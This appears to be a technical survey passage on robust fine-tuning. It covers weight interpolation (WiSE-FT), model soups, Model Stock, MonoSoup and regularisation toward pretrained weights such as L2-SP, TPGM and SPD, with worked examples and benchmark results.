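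Interpolation can help even when the zero-shot head is weak. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30 percent on the satellite and wildlife tasks, and interpolation still helped on both. The head can also be built without a text encoder. For a vision transformer pretrained on JFT, a large labelled image collection, Wortsman and colleagues built one by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand. At α = 0.8, interpolation raised accuracy under distribution shift by 2.2 points over fine-tuning, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.2 points.

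Reward models may fail this condition. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them, which a pretrained language model has no built-in way to do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that scaling a reward model's update to α = 0.75 helped somewhat in one setting, but smaller values made the model substantially worse on both the source data and the shifted data. The pretrained model's lack of a scoring ability is a plausible reason, though the experiments don't isolate it.

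### Object detectors and normalisation statistics

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) applied interpolation to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, in *Losing the name before the box*. They fine-tuned detectors on small datasets of 22 classes, with 185 training images each, and then measured coverage, the share of objects from classes outside the new task that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes still fits. For the YOLOX detector, coverage fell from 92.1 percent to 82.3 percent on the tabletop-22 dataset and to 74.1 percent on cardd-22.

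Giving the pretrained weights a 25% share in the interpolation raised coverage for all three detectors on both datasets tested, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. This is α = 0.75 in WiSE-FT's notation, though the detector study uses α for the pretrained share. Larger pretrained shares lowered accuracy much more. YOLOX's accuracy on tabletop-22 was 80.7 after fine-tuning, 80.0 at α = 0.75, 66.6 at α = 0.5 and 24.2 at α = 0.25. The default that works for CLIP, α = 0.5, would have been a bad choice here.

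The head is again a likely reason. The part of the detector that classifies objects had to change shape to fit the new classes, so there were no matching pretrained weights to mix in, and Bui and colleagues kept the fine-tuned version. As α falls, the features that head receives become less like the ones it was trained on.

They also found that the results depend on whether the batch normalisation statistics are averaged along with the weights. Batch normalisation layers store a running mean and variance of their inputs and use them to rescale activations. Gradient descent does not train these statistics, so a program that averages only the trainable weights leaves them at their fine-tuned values. On YOLOX, averaging the statistics as well accounted for about 35 percent of the recovered coverage on cardd-22 and about 55 percent on tabletop-22. It also raised accuracy on the new task by almost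 a point.

Interpolating the statistics worked better than the obvious alternatives. Recalculating them on images from the new task, as domain-adaptation research usually recommends, gave about the same accuracy on that task but 2 to 3.5 points less coverage. Fully restoring the pretrained statistics recovered most of the coverage but lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. Bui and colleagues tested the weights and statistics separately on only one detector, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. CLIP's vision transformers store no such statistics, but the example code from Wortsman and colleagues averages every stored array, so it would also average the statistics in a network that has them.

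### Choosing α without shifted data

Someone who needs robustness to unknown conditions has no shifted data for tuning α. Choosing α by in-distribution accuracy works tolerably well for CLIP. In the ViT-L/14 experiment, ImageNet accuracy was highest for α between 0.6 and 0.7, where shifted accuracy was between 76.0 and 74.9 percent. That is 1.4 to 2.5 points below the best value but far above the fine-tuned model's 68.6. This method biases the choice towards the fine-tuned model because in-distribution accuracy doesn't measure robustness.

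Published results often rely on the test data to choose α. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), on searching for fashion products, selects α from ten values by performance on the evaluation benchmarks and calls this standard practice for WiSE-FT. It argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. This is partly reasonable, since α = 0.5 was only half a point below the best value on CLIP's average across distribution shifts. But the detector results show that the best α varies a lot between settings, so a user can infer little about other data from a value tuned on the benchmark.

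Bui and colleagues suggest instead deciding how much in-distribution accuracy to give up, then mixing in as much of the pretrained model as that limit allows. They tested a version of this rule on six combinations of detector and dataset, each time choosing the mixture from five and applying it to the sixth. With a limit of one point, the pretrained share was always between 0.25 and 0.27, and coverage improved in every held-out case. With limits from a quarter of a point to five points, the average share ranged from 0.15 to 0.36. The rule requires coverage measurements from some earlier tasks, but none from the new task.

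α can also vary from one test image to the next. In *DaWin* (2024), a fixed α of 0.8 gave 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 51.0 percent under distribution shift. Setting α for each image from the two models' highest scores gave 76.6 and 54.3 percent, but drawing α at random from a bell curve centred on 0.5 gave 77.5 and 54.1 percent. Most of the gain under shift therefore seems to have come from using a smaller α on average, rather than from adapting it to each image.

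Using separate coefficients for different parts of the network also has limits. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) combines two models from successive stages of training, fitting one coefficient for each of 499 weight arrays on stored training examples. Fitting a coefficient for every individual weight instead led to overfitting, as the loss on those examples fell but retrieval became slightly worse.

Sometimes interpolation has nothing to recover. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, describes its interpolation as "insurance we did not need". The interpolated model had a word error rate of 8.71 percent on a held-out test set, between the two original models' 7.95 and 9.18 percent.

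### Reasoning models and the variety of their answers

In language models, researchers have used interpolation to bring back several things that fine-tuning removes, including refusals of harmful requests. For models that solve mathematics problems, what fine-tuning removes is variety. Such a model can make several attempts at a problem, after which a checker or a majority vote picks an answer. If ρ is the chance that one attempt at a given problem succeeds, the chance that at least one of K attempts does is

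Pass@K = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴷ

Two models with the same average ρ can have very different Pass@4 scores. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of two problems, its Pass@4 is 94 percent. If it always solves one and never the other, its Pass@4 is 50 percent, because the extra attempts repeat the same answers.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning pushes models towards the second pattern. They trained small Gemma and Qwen models for ten epochs on worked solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. The success rate of single attempts kept rising, but Pass@K for larger K peaked early and then declined. By the end, the models put most of their probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

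Averaging the final model's weights equally with those saved after the first epoch gave a higher single-attempt success rate than the final model and a higher Pass@K than the early one. On a set of competition problems, picking the best of many attempts worked 5 to 7 percent better with the averaged model than with the final model. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which depends on the model sometimes finding correct answers on its own. Sampling more randomly, the usual way to get varied answers, evened out success across problems but made the average attempt worse.

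This differs from WiSE-FT because the earlier model had already had some fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues also tested mostly on the same kind of problem they trained on. Their results show that interpolation can preserve variety, which is a different benefit from robustness to new kinds of data.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learning updates

To examine robustness more directly, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 mathematics problems, either by supervised fine-tuning on fixed solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers. They multiplied each model's total change in weights by a factor λ between 0 and 2. Values below 1 interpolate towards the pretrained model, as in WiSE-FT, and values above 1 extrapolate past the trained one. Five mathematics tests measured in-distribution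 accuracy, and seven tests of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following measured how well the models had kept their other abilities.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered general accuracy by 2.9. Reinforcement learning raised mathematics accuracy by 10.0 points and general accuracy by 0.7. Xu and colleagues looked for values of λ that improved on the trained model in both respects. These values were below 1 for supervised updates and above 1 for reinforcement-learning updates. Scaling up a supervised update made the model forget more, but general accuracy stayed close to its original level when they scaled up a reinforcement-learning update.

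Part of this contrast may arise because reinforcement learning had not progressed as far along its path as supervised training had at λ = 1. Xu and colleagues caution that the learning rate and length of training affect where the best values fall. In the 4-billion-parameter model, supervised training had changed the predictions on mathematics text much more than reinforcement learning had (7.35 compared with 2.66, where 0 means identical predictions).

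But the length of the step can't easily explain the whole difference. On general text, the supervised update changed predictions by 2.87 and the reinforcement-learning update by only 0.30. For small updates this measure grows with the square of λ, so doubling the reinforcement-learning update should raise its change on general text to roughly 1.2, less than half the supervised change. Its change on mathematics text would be about 10.6, which is larger than the supervised one.

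## Averaging several fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT averages one fine-tuned model with the pretrained model, but a project usually produces many fine-tuned models because practitioners try different learning rates, training lengths and random seeds. They keep the model with the highest validation accuracy and discard the others. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) proposed averaging the weights of several of these models instead. The average, called a model soup, requires no further training and takes no more compute to run than a single model.

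### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup averages all k models:

θ(soup) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

One badly trained model can spoil this average. A greedy soup tests each model before including it:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out validation data.
2. Start the soup with the best one.
3. Go down the list, adding each model to the average on trial. Keep it if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

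Suppose models A, B and C score 80.0, 79.5 and 79.2 percent. The soup starts as A. The average of A and B scores 80.6 percent, so B stays in. The average of all three scores 80.4 percent, so the final soup is the average of A and B. The average of A and C might also have scored higher than A, but the procedure never tests that pair.

A greedy soup never does worse than the best single model on the validation data. Those data come from the same source as the training set (for ImageNet, about 2 percent of the training images), so the method needs no examples from a shifted distribution.

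### Results on ImageNet and its shifts

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, each time choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation at random. Every run started from a head already trained by linear probing, so the results don't include the effects of starting with an untrained head. The greedy soup averaged five of the 72 models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the average over the usual five shifted test sets.

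| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best single model | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift, so choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy leaves its robustness largely to chance. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) later evaluated 70 of these models and found accuracies from 75.0 to 80.4 percent on ImageNet and from 36.7 to 50.7 percent on the shifted sets. The greedy soup was therefore about as robust as the most robust of the 70 runs, which nobody could have identified without shifted test data.

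The ensembles, which have to run every member on every image, did better than the corresponding soups on ImageNet but worse under distribution shift. With ViT-G, a much larger vision transformer pretrained on the three-billion-image version of JFT, a greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tuned models scored 90.94 percent on ImageNet and 85.0 percent under shift. A greedy ensemble scored 90.93 and 84.3, and the best single model by validation accuracy scored 90.72 and 84.4. The soup's gains over the single model were small but statistically significant on ImageNet and on every shifted set except ObjectNet. With ALIGN, an image–text model similar to CLIP, a greedy soup of five out of twelve models gained 0.5 points on ImageNet.

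Soups beat ensembles on some kinds of shift but not others. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. On images with synthetic noise, blur and weather, a uniform soup scored 30.9 percent and an ensemble of the same models scored 30.0. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, the ensemble scored 0.7 and 0.2 points higher than the soup. Wortsman and colleagues also found that soups, unlike ensembles, do little to improve calibration.

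### Why averaging can help

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (DiWA), split the expected error of an averaged model into four parts. Imagine repeating the whole fine-tuning procedure many times, with a new seed and new settings each time. If M of these runs go into the average, then for squared error

expected error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance + O(Δ²)

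The bias is the error in the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how much a single run's prediction varies around that average, and the covariance measures how much two runs' predictions vary in the same direction. Averaging more models reduces the variance term but does not change the bias.

Averaging helps more when the covariance is lower. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, averaging two models reduces the sum of the variance and covariance terms to 0.8, and averaging ten reduces it to 0.64. If the covariance is 0.2, two models are enough to reduce it to 0.6. Averaging two models that make different mistakes can therefore work better than averaging ten that make similar ones.

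The last term, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, arises from averaging weights instead of outputs. Δ is how far the members' weights lie from their average. Near that average, each member's output is approximately the averaged model's output plus a correction proportional to the member's displacement. The displacements sum to zero, so the corrections cancel when the outputs are averaged, leaving only terms that grow with the square of the distance. A soup therefore behaves like an ensemble as long as its members are close together.

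The two-input example from the distortion theory shows both the bias and the locality problem. The correct output at the unfamiliar input is 1. Fine-tuning from a head of 0 gives 0.786 there, and fine-tuning from a head of 0.5 gives 0.832. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0.809, which is no real improvement because both err in the same direction. At the training input, the average is still almost exactly right, at 1.001. A run that starts from a head of 2 errs in the opposite direction at the unfamiliar input, with an output of 1.817, but the resulting network is too far from the first to average safely. Their average gives 1.30 at the unfamiliar input and 1.19 at the training input, which both networks had fitted exactly.

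A soup therefore cannot remove distortion that every run shares, though WiSE-FT can reduce it by mixing the pretrained weights back in. Soups can remove the scatter between runs, which for CLIP was much wider under shift (14 points from worst to best) than on ImageNet (just over 5). This fits with the greedy soup's larger gain under shift (2.9 points, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet), although nobody has measured the four terms for these models.

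### Model Stock

Jang, Yun and Han (2024) found that fine-tuned weights perform better the closer they are to the centre of the region where such weights lie, which can be thought of as the average of a very large number of runs. Their method, *Model Stock*, estimates this centre by averaging only two fine-tuned models and moving the result towards the pretrained weights.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the two models' updates in one layer, meaning the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones. Suppose each update consists of a shared part s, which leads to the centre, and a random part peculiar to the run. If the random parts have equal length and are perpendicular to s and to each other, then the angle between the updates reveals how much of each one is shared. When c is the cosine of that angle, the closest one can get to the centre by scaling the average update is

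W = W₀ + λ · (d₁ + d₂)/2, where λ = 2c/(1 + c)

For example, take d₁ = (1, 1, 0) and d₂ = (1, 0, 1), with shared part (1, 0, 0). Their cosine is 0.5, so λ is 0.67. Each fine-tuned model is at distance 1 from the centre, their plain average is at 0.71, and the scaled average is at 0.58. If the updates pointed in the same direction, λ would be 1 and the method would keep the plain average; if they were perpendicular, λ would be 0 and the layer would return to its pretrained weights. Model Stock is in effect WiSE-FT applied to the average of two models, with a separate α for each layer, chosen without validation data.

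Model Stock, using two fine-tuned models, came close to the accuracy of model soups made from 48 but did not clearly beat them, though Jang and colleagues describe its result as better. With CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a class-name head, Model Stock scored 79.8 percent on ImageNet and 50.9 percent under distribution shift. A greedy soup selected from 48 models scored 80.4 and 50.8 percent, and a uniform soup of all 48 scored 79.7 and 52.0 percent.

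### Models that do not average well

Soups depend on linear mode connectivity, which fine-tuned models usually inherit from a shared starting point. Without a shared starting point, averaging fails. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models independently on the same text and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Soups of two models scored 35.4 percent on average, close to the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing, while ensembles of two scored 57 to 63 percent on average, depending on the models' size. When they instead trained eight copies of one pretrained Llama model further on mathematical text, the soup scored slightly higher than the ensemble, at 41.3 percent compared with 40.6 percent.

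Vision models show the same contrast. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten small transformers on ImageNet and fine-tuned each in 24 ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The distance in weight space between pretrained models was about 2,750, compared with an average of 325 between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned versions. They averaged models across all ten pretraining runs after using Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's units to match another's. No average scored above 1 percent accuracy, the rate for guessing.

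A shared starting point does not guarantee a gain, though. Falk and colleagues averaged models that had the same pretraining and differed in a single setting. Averaging over seeds sometimes beat the best member, but averaging over learning rates, optimizers or types of head almost always did worse. Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolating between the weights of CLIP models lowered accuracy mainly when the learning rate was high. They also report smaller gains from averaging for a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k than for CLIP and ALIGN.

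Models can also be too similar for averaging to help much. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) fine-tuned a small model for multiple-choice decisions with four different seeds. The soup was 0.3 points more accurate than the average of its members (95 percent interval −0.6 to 1.3). The paper also averaged four specialists, each trained with one extra kind of data. The averaged model kept 52 percent of the specialists' gains on their own skills, while two models trained on all the data together achieved 116 and 120 percent of those gains. If the training data are available, joint training is the better way to combine skills.

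Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran the largest study of pairs, merging all 2,415 pairs from the 70 CLIP models. They compared each merged model with the better of its two members, separately for ImageNet and the shifted sets. A substantial fraction of the merged models did worse on both. In the most extreme case, merging two models with about 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet produced a model with 13.2 percent. Gains on both came from a limited group of pairs whose updates pointed in similar directions.

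### Diversity and alignment

This last finding seems to contradict both DiWA, in which diversity makes averaging useful, and Wortsman and colleagues, who used the same family of CLIP models and found that averaging helped more when the angle between two updates was *larger*.

Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies measured success. Wortsman and colleagues compared the averaged model with the mean accuracy of its members, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better member. If two models score 80 and 76 percent and the averaged model scores 79, averaging gains a point by the first standard and loses a point by the second. Very different models often differ in quality too, which makes the second standard hard to meet.

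The studies also merged models differently. Wortsman and colleagues took plain averages, while the pairwise study used Model Stock, which moves the merged model closer to the starting model when the pair is poorly aligned. The starting model, CLIP with a probed head, scored 75.4 percent on ImageNet and 46.2 percent under shift, so moving towards it lowers the accuracy of good models and raises that of bad ones. Merging the model that was best on ImageNet with the one that was best under shift gave 79.4 and 50.5 percent, slightly below the better member on both measures. Merging the two models that were worst on those measures gave 78.1 and 47.8 percent, which was 1.6 and 9.2 points above the better member. The merging formula therefore accounts for part of the link between alignment and success.

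A return to a 75 percent model cannot fully explain a drop to 13 percent. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also built ordinary soups by starting with the best model on ImageNet and adding only models whose updates were sufficiently aligned with those already included. These soups performed about as well as greedy soups, so alignment is evidently useful for excluding unsuitable models from the average.

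Even so, DiWA requires the models' weights to be close together, which aligned updates don't guarantee. Two updates of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 end 4.5 units apart, while two perpendicular updates of length 1 end only 1.4 units apart. The perpendicular pair is safer to average, even though its directions differ more. DiWA also needs the models' predictions to differ, which neither cosine nor distance measures directly.

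Both requirements can therefore be met if the members make different errors while their weights remain in one connected region. Wortsman and colleagues' results at different learning rates support this. At low rates, soups and ensembles performed alike, but neither did especially well. At moderate rates, both did well. At high rates, the ensembles outperformed the soups, as one would expect if the members still made different errors but their weights had moved too far apart to average.

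Two experiments increased diversity without leaving the connected region. Fuller and colleagues briefly trained four copies of one pretrained model with different self-supervised objectives (ways of learning from unlabelled images), then fine-tuned each on ImageNet. They tested 64 mixtures of the four models' weights on eight test sets. A mixture was the best model on every set, with gains of up to 3 points on corrupted images. Chung, An and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, found that ordinary fine-tuning runs of a driving model were too alike for a soup to help much. Before fine-tuning three copies, they set a different random selection of small weights to zero in each. The copies ended further apart, but performance stayed stable along the lines between them, and their average was more robust to noise, weather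 and lighting changes than an ordinary soup.

A more decisive test would take the plain average of each of the 2,415 CLIP pairs and relate the gains to the distance between weights and the overlap in errors, holding the individual models' accuracy fixed.

### MonoSoup and the case for a single model

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude from their pairwise study that good merges strengthen some directions of the update and weaken others, and that one can do the same within a single model. Their method, MonoSoup, uses singular value decomposition, which writes each layer's update as a sum of simple matrices with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, called singular values. It divides the sum into a strong part, containing the first k directions, and a weak part with the rest, and rescales them separately:

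new update = λ(strong) · strong part + λ(weak) · weak part

λ(weak) = ρ + (1 − ρ)q

λ(strong) = 1 − λ(weak)

Here ρ is (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which is large when the singular values fall off slowly, and q is the length of the weak part divided by the length of the whole update. One version of MonoSoup chooses k so that the strong part holds at least 80 percent of the sum of squared singular values. Another sets k automatically from an estimate of how many directions the update effectively uses.

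If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the 80 percent rule gives k = 2. Then ρ is 0.06 and q is 0.30, so MonoSoup keeps about 65 percent of the two strong directions and 35 percent of the two weak ones. Both coefficients are normally below 1, so MonoSoup normally shrinks the update. It resembles WiSE-FT with a different α for each part of each layer and, despite its name, does not average several fine-tuned models.

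Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that removing the weak directions from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lowered accuracy both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, even when the remaining directions held 95 percent of the squared strength.

They say MonoSoup matches or exceeds methods that need many models. The table shows their comparison, in percent, for CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a class-name head. The single-model results are for the first of two fine-tuned models, which performed similarly.

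| Method | Fine-tuned models needed | ImageNet | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |

MonoSoup is the most robust method here, but it scores 1.5 points lower on ImageNet than the greedy soup. It beats WiSE-FT by 0.6 points under distribution shift, so most of its benefit comes from moving back towards the pretrained weights, which WiSE-FT also does.

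MonoSoup did less well on the models with probed heads. Its automatic version scored 50.9 percent under shift when applied to the model that was most robust to begin with, about the same as the greedy soup, but finding that model requires shifted data. When applied to the best model on ImageNet, which is the one a practitioner would normally have, it scored 80.3 percent on ImageNet and 48.9 percent under shift, compared with 81.0 and 50.8 for the greedy soup. MonoSoup can therefore improve a single model quickly, in about three seconds for this network, but it doesn't reliably replace a soup.

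MonoSoup's results on language models are also modest. After Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on English mathematics problems, its average accuracy on such problems in eight languages fell from 32.6 to 30.6 percent. MonoSoup raised it to 33.8 percent. The comparison did not include a soup of many models.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used CKA on ImageNet-A images to measure how much two of the CLIP models had changed internally. In the network's last block, similarity to the pretrained features was 0.92 for the model most robust to shift and 0.67 for the least robust one. This is consistent with the idea that larger feature changes harm robustness, but the comparison covers only two models, and both runs started from a probed head. MonoSoup raised the least robust model's accuracy under shift by at least 6 points but raised its similarity only to 0.71, so similarity in that block accounts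 for little of the improvement by itself.

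## Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

Interpolation and Model Stock pull a model back towards its pretrained weights once training is over. The alternative is to hold the model near those weights while it trains. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² + (β/2) · ‖v‖²

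Here θ stands for the weights carried over from the pretrained network, θ₀ for their pretrained values and v for the weights of the new head. The method is called L2-SP, where SP means "starting point". The head has no pretrained values, so the penalty pulls its weights towards zero. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which is an odd target for a network chosen for its pretrained weights.

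### The penalty in a linear model

A linear model with squared error shows what the penalty does. Choose axes along which the training inputs are uncorrelated, and let s be the sum of the squared inputs along one of them. If w* is the weight that best fits the training data on that axis, the loss there is, up to a constant,

(s/2)(w − w*)² + (λ/2)(w − w₀)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s(w − w*) + λ(w − w₀) = 0, and therefore

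w − w₀ = s/(s + λ) · (w* − w₀)

The weight moves a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way from its pretrained value to the task optimum. With λ = 1, it moves 90 percent of the way in a strong direction (s = 9) and 9 percent in a weak one (s = 0.1). Li and colleagues derive the same formula for a deep network near a minimum, with the curvature of the loss in place of s, but only under strong simplifying assumptions.

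The table gives the final weight when the pretrained value is 1, the task optimum is 2 and λ is 1.

| Strength s | No penalty | L2-SP | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| 0 (absent from the training data) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, L2-SP has no advantage over training without a penalty, because gradient descent never changes a weight that receives no gradient from the data, whereas weight decay shrinks it toward zero. L2-SP helps in the middle row, where the training data contain so little evidence that noise or coincidence may determine the optimum.

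Suppose a shifted input has the value 3 along the weak axis. If the pretrained weight was right, unpenalised training gives an error of 3 and L2-SP an error of 0.27. If the task needs a weight of 2, unpenalised training gives no error and L2-SP an error of 2.73. The penalty depends only on distance from the pretrained weights, not on whether they suit the task, so the same setting protects in the first case and underfits in the second.

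### The penalty and the random head

The formula describes a single layer, so it leaves out the random head. In the earlier two-input example, fine-tuning from a head of zero ended with a feature weight of 1.272 and a head of 0.786, when both should have been 1. Adding λ(b₁ − 1)² to that loss, with no penalty on the head, leaves a single minimum at b₁ = 1 and v = 1. Any positive λ therefore removes the distortion completely if training runs long enough.

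When λ is small, the penalty takes a while to work. The network first fits the training example and ends up near the distorted solution, then moves back along the curve vb₁ = 1 at a speed proportional to λ. Stopping training as soon as the network fits the data therefore gives almost none of the benefit.

The result does not hold when the pretrained features are imperfect. In the three-input example, where pretraining gave the feature weights (1, 0.5, 1), a model trained to convergence with a very weak penalty predicts 1.33 at the unfamiliar input. The correct answer is 1, and linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT all predict values closer to it.

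### Accuracy on new tasks

Li and colleagues pretrained ResNets on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. They measured forgetting by putting the original head back on the fine-tuned features and testing on the pretraining task.

| Fine-tuning task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on the old task, weight decay | Points lost on the old task, L2-SP |
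|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors (67 kinds of room) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech-256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech-256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The penalty preserves the old features and adds less than 1 percent to the computation per step. However, all the accuracies on the new tasks were measured on in-distribution data. The Stanford Dogs accuracy may also be inflated for networks that stay close to the pretrained one, because the dataset overlaps with ImageNet and the pretrained network may already have trained on some of the test photographs.

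*Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed L2-SP's gain on Caltech, but found that it did worse than weight decay on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet. The linear formula predicts this underfitting when the task optimum is far from the pretrained weights. On those datasets, the best combination was usually L2-SP for the lower layers and weight decay for the upper ones.

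### Hard limits on distance

A penalty discourages movement without forbidding it. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, set a maximum distance γ instead. After each training step gives a layer new weights Ŵ, they project these back inside the limit:

W = W₀ + min(1, γ/‖Ŵ − W₀‖) · (Ŵ − W₀)

If a layer's weights start at (1, 1) and a step takes them to (4, 5), the change is (3, 4), with length 5. A limit of 2 on that length shrinks the change to (1.2, 1.6), so the weights end at (2.2, 2.6). If the change is already within the limit, it stays the same.

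"Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning" tests both Euclidean distance and the maximum absolute row sum (MARS) as measures of distance from the pretrained weights. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights feeding one unit. MARS adds up the absolute changes in each row and takes the largest total. When a convolutional layer is written as a matrix, larger images repeat the same weights in more rows. This repetition increases the Euclidean distance but not MARS, because each weight appears at most once in a row.

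A ResNet-101 scored an average of 71.4 percent across seven small datasets without regularisation, 77.1 with L2-SP, 79.8 with a hard limit on ordinary distance and 80.9 with a hard limit on MARS. One aircraft dataset accounts for half of the 2.7-point gap between L2-SP and the hard limit on ordinary distance, and L2-SP did better on Caltech. These tests are again in-distribution.

For convex problems, every penalty strength has an equivalent hard limit, but Gouk and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only at a stationary point of the penalised loss. In practice people stop training when accuracy levels off, and in their runs the training loss was often still falling then. The slow slide in the two-input example is a small case of this. Projection enforces the hard limit at every step, so it takes full effect however early training stops.

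### Learning a limit for each layer

One limit for all layers is crude, but a vision transformer of the ViT-B size has 154 separate groups of parameters, far too many to tune by hand. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (TPGM), learn the limits during training:

1. Take an ordinary training step.
2. Freeze the weights, project them with the current limits, and compute the loss on a batch of validation data. Adjust each limit by gradient descent to reduce that loss.
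3. Project the weights with the new limits.

The limits on how far each layer can move from its pretrained weights start near zero, and a layer's limit grows only if moving further helps on data not used to train the weights. The learned limits were tighter for layers near the input.

Tian and colleagues support the method with an error bound for linear models in which projection reduces errors outside the span of the training data. The bound covers any weights that fit the training data. But gradient descent from the pretrained weights changes them only within that span, so the solution it reaches has no changes outside the span for projection to reverse. The bound therefore does not explain the experimental gains.

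Fast trainable projection (FTP) avoids most of the extra computation. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient from each new training batch to judge whether the previous step went too far. If moving further from the pretrained weights would lower the loss on the new batch, the layer's limit grows, and otherwise it shrinks. With no validation batch and no second training loop, FTP ran about 35 percent faster than TPGM.

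The two studies fine-tuned ResNet-50s on DomainNet's photographs and tested them on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CLIP, ID | CLIP, OOD | MoCo-v3, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.9 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| One hard MARS limit for all layers | 77.2 | 28.2 | 36.5 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 36.2 |
| LP-FT | 80.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
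| TPGM | 83.6 | 39.7 | 36.9 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 39.9 | 37.6 |

With CLIP, plain L2-SP gains 4.1 points under distribution shift, compared with 5.8 for FTP. It beats LP-FT there but does slightly worse than LP-FT with MoCo-v3. A single hard limit on distance from the pretrained weights worked very well for Gouk and colleagues, but with CLIP it does worse than no regularisation, and Tian and colleagues found it very sensitive to tuning.

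Learned distance limits helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the photographs, TPGM raised CLIP's OOD accuracy from 19.1 to 30.4 percent, while L2-SP raised it to 23.0. Training little more than the normalisation layers gave 30.0 percent. Much of TPGM's advantage may therefore come simply from changing less of the network.

### Selective Projection Decay

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that the weakness of L2-SP is that it pulls on every layer all the time. Their method, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), pulls a layer back only when

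c = −g · (θ − θ₀) < 0

where g is the gradient for that layer. The vector −g is the direction that lowers the task loss fastest, and θ − θ₀ is the layer's movement so far. A negative c means that the two point in broadly opposite directions, so that moving back towards the pretrained weights would *reduce* the loss on the current batch.

The optimizer first takes its usual step to θ̃. If c is negative, SPD then applies

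θ = θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), where r = max(0, d_new − d_old)/d_new

Here d_old and d_new are the layer's distances from its pretrained weights before and after the step. If a step takes a layer from distance 2.0 to 2.1, r is 0.048. Setting λ to 1 returns the layer to a distance of 2.0, and setting λ to 2 reduces the distance to 1.9.

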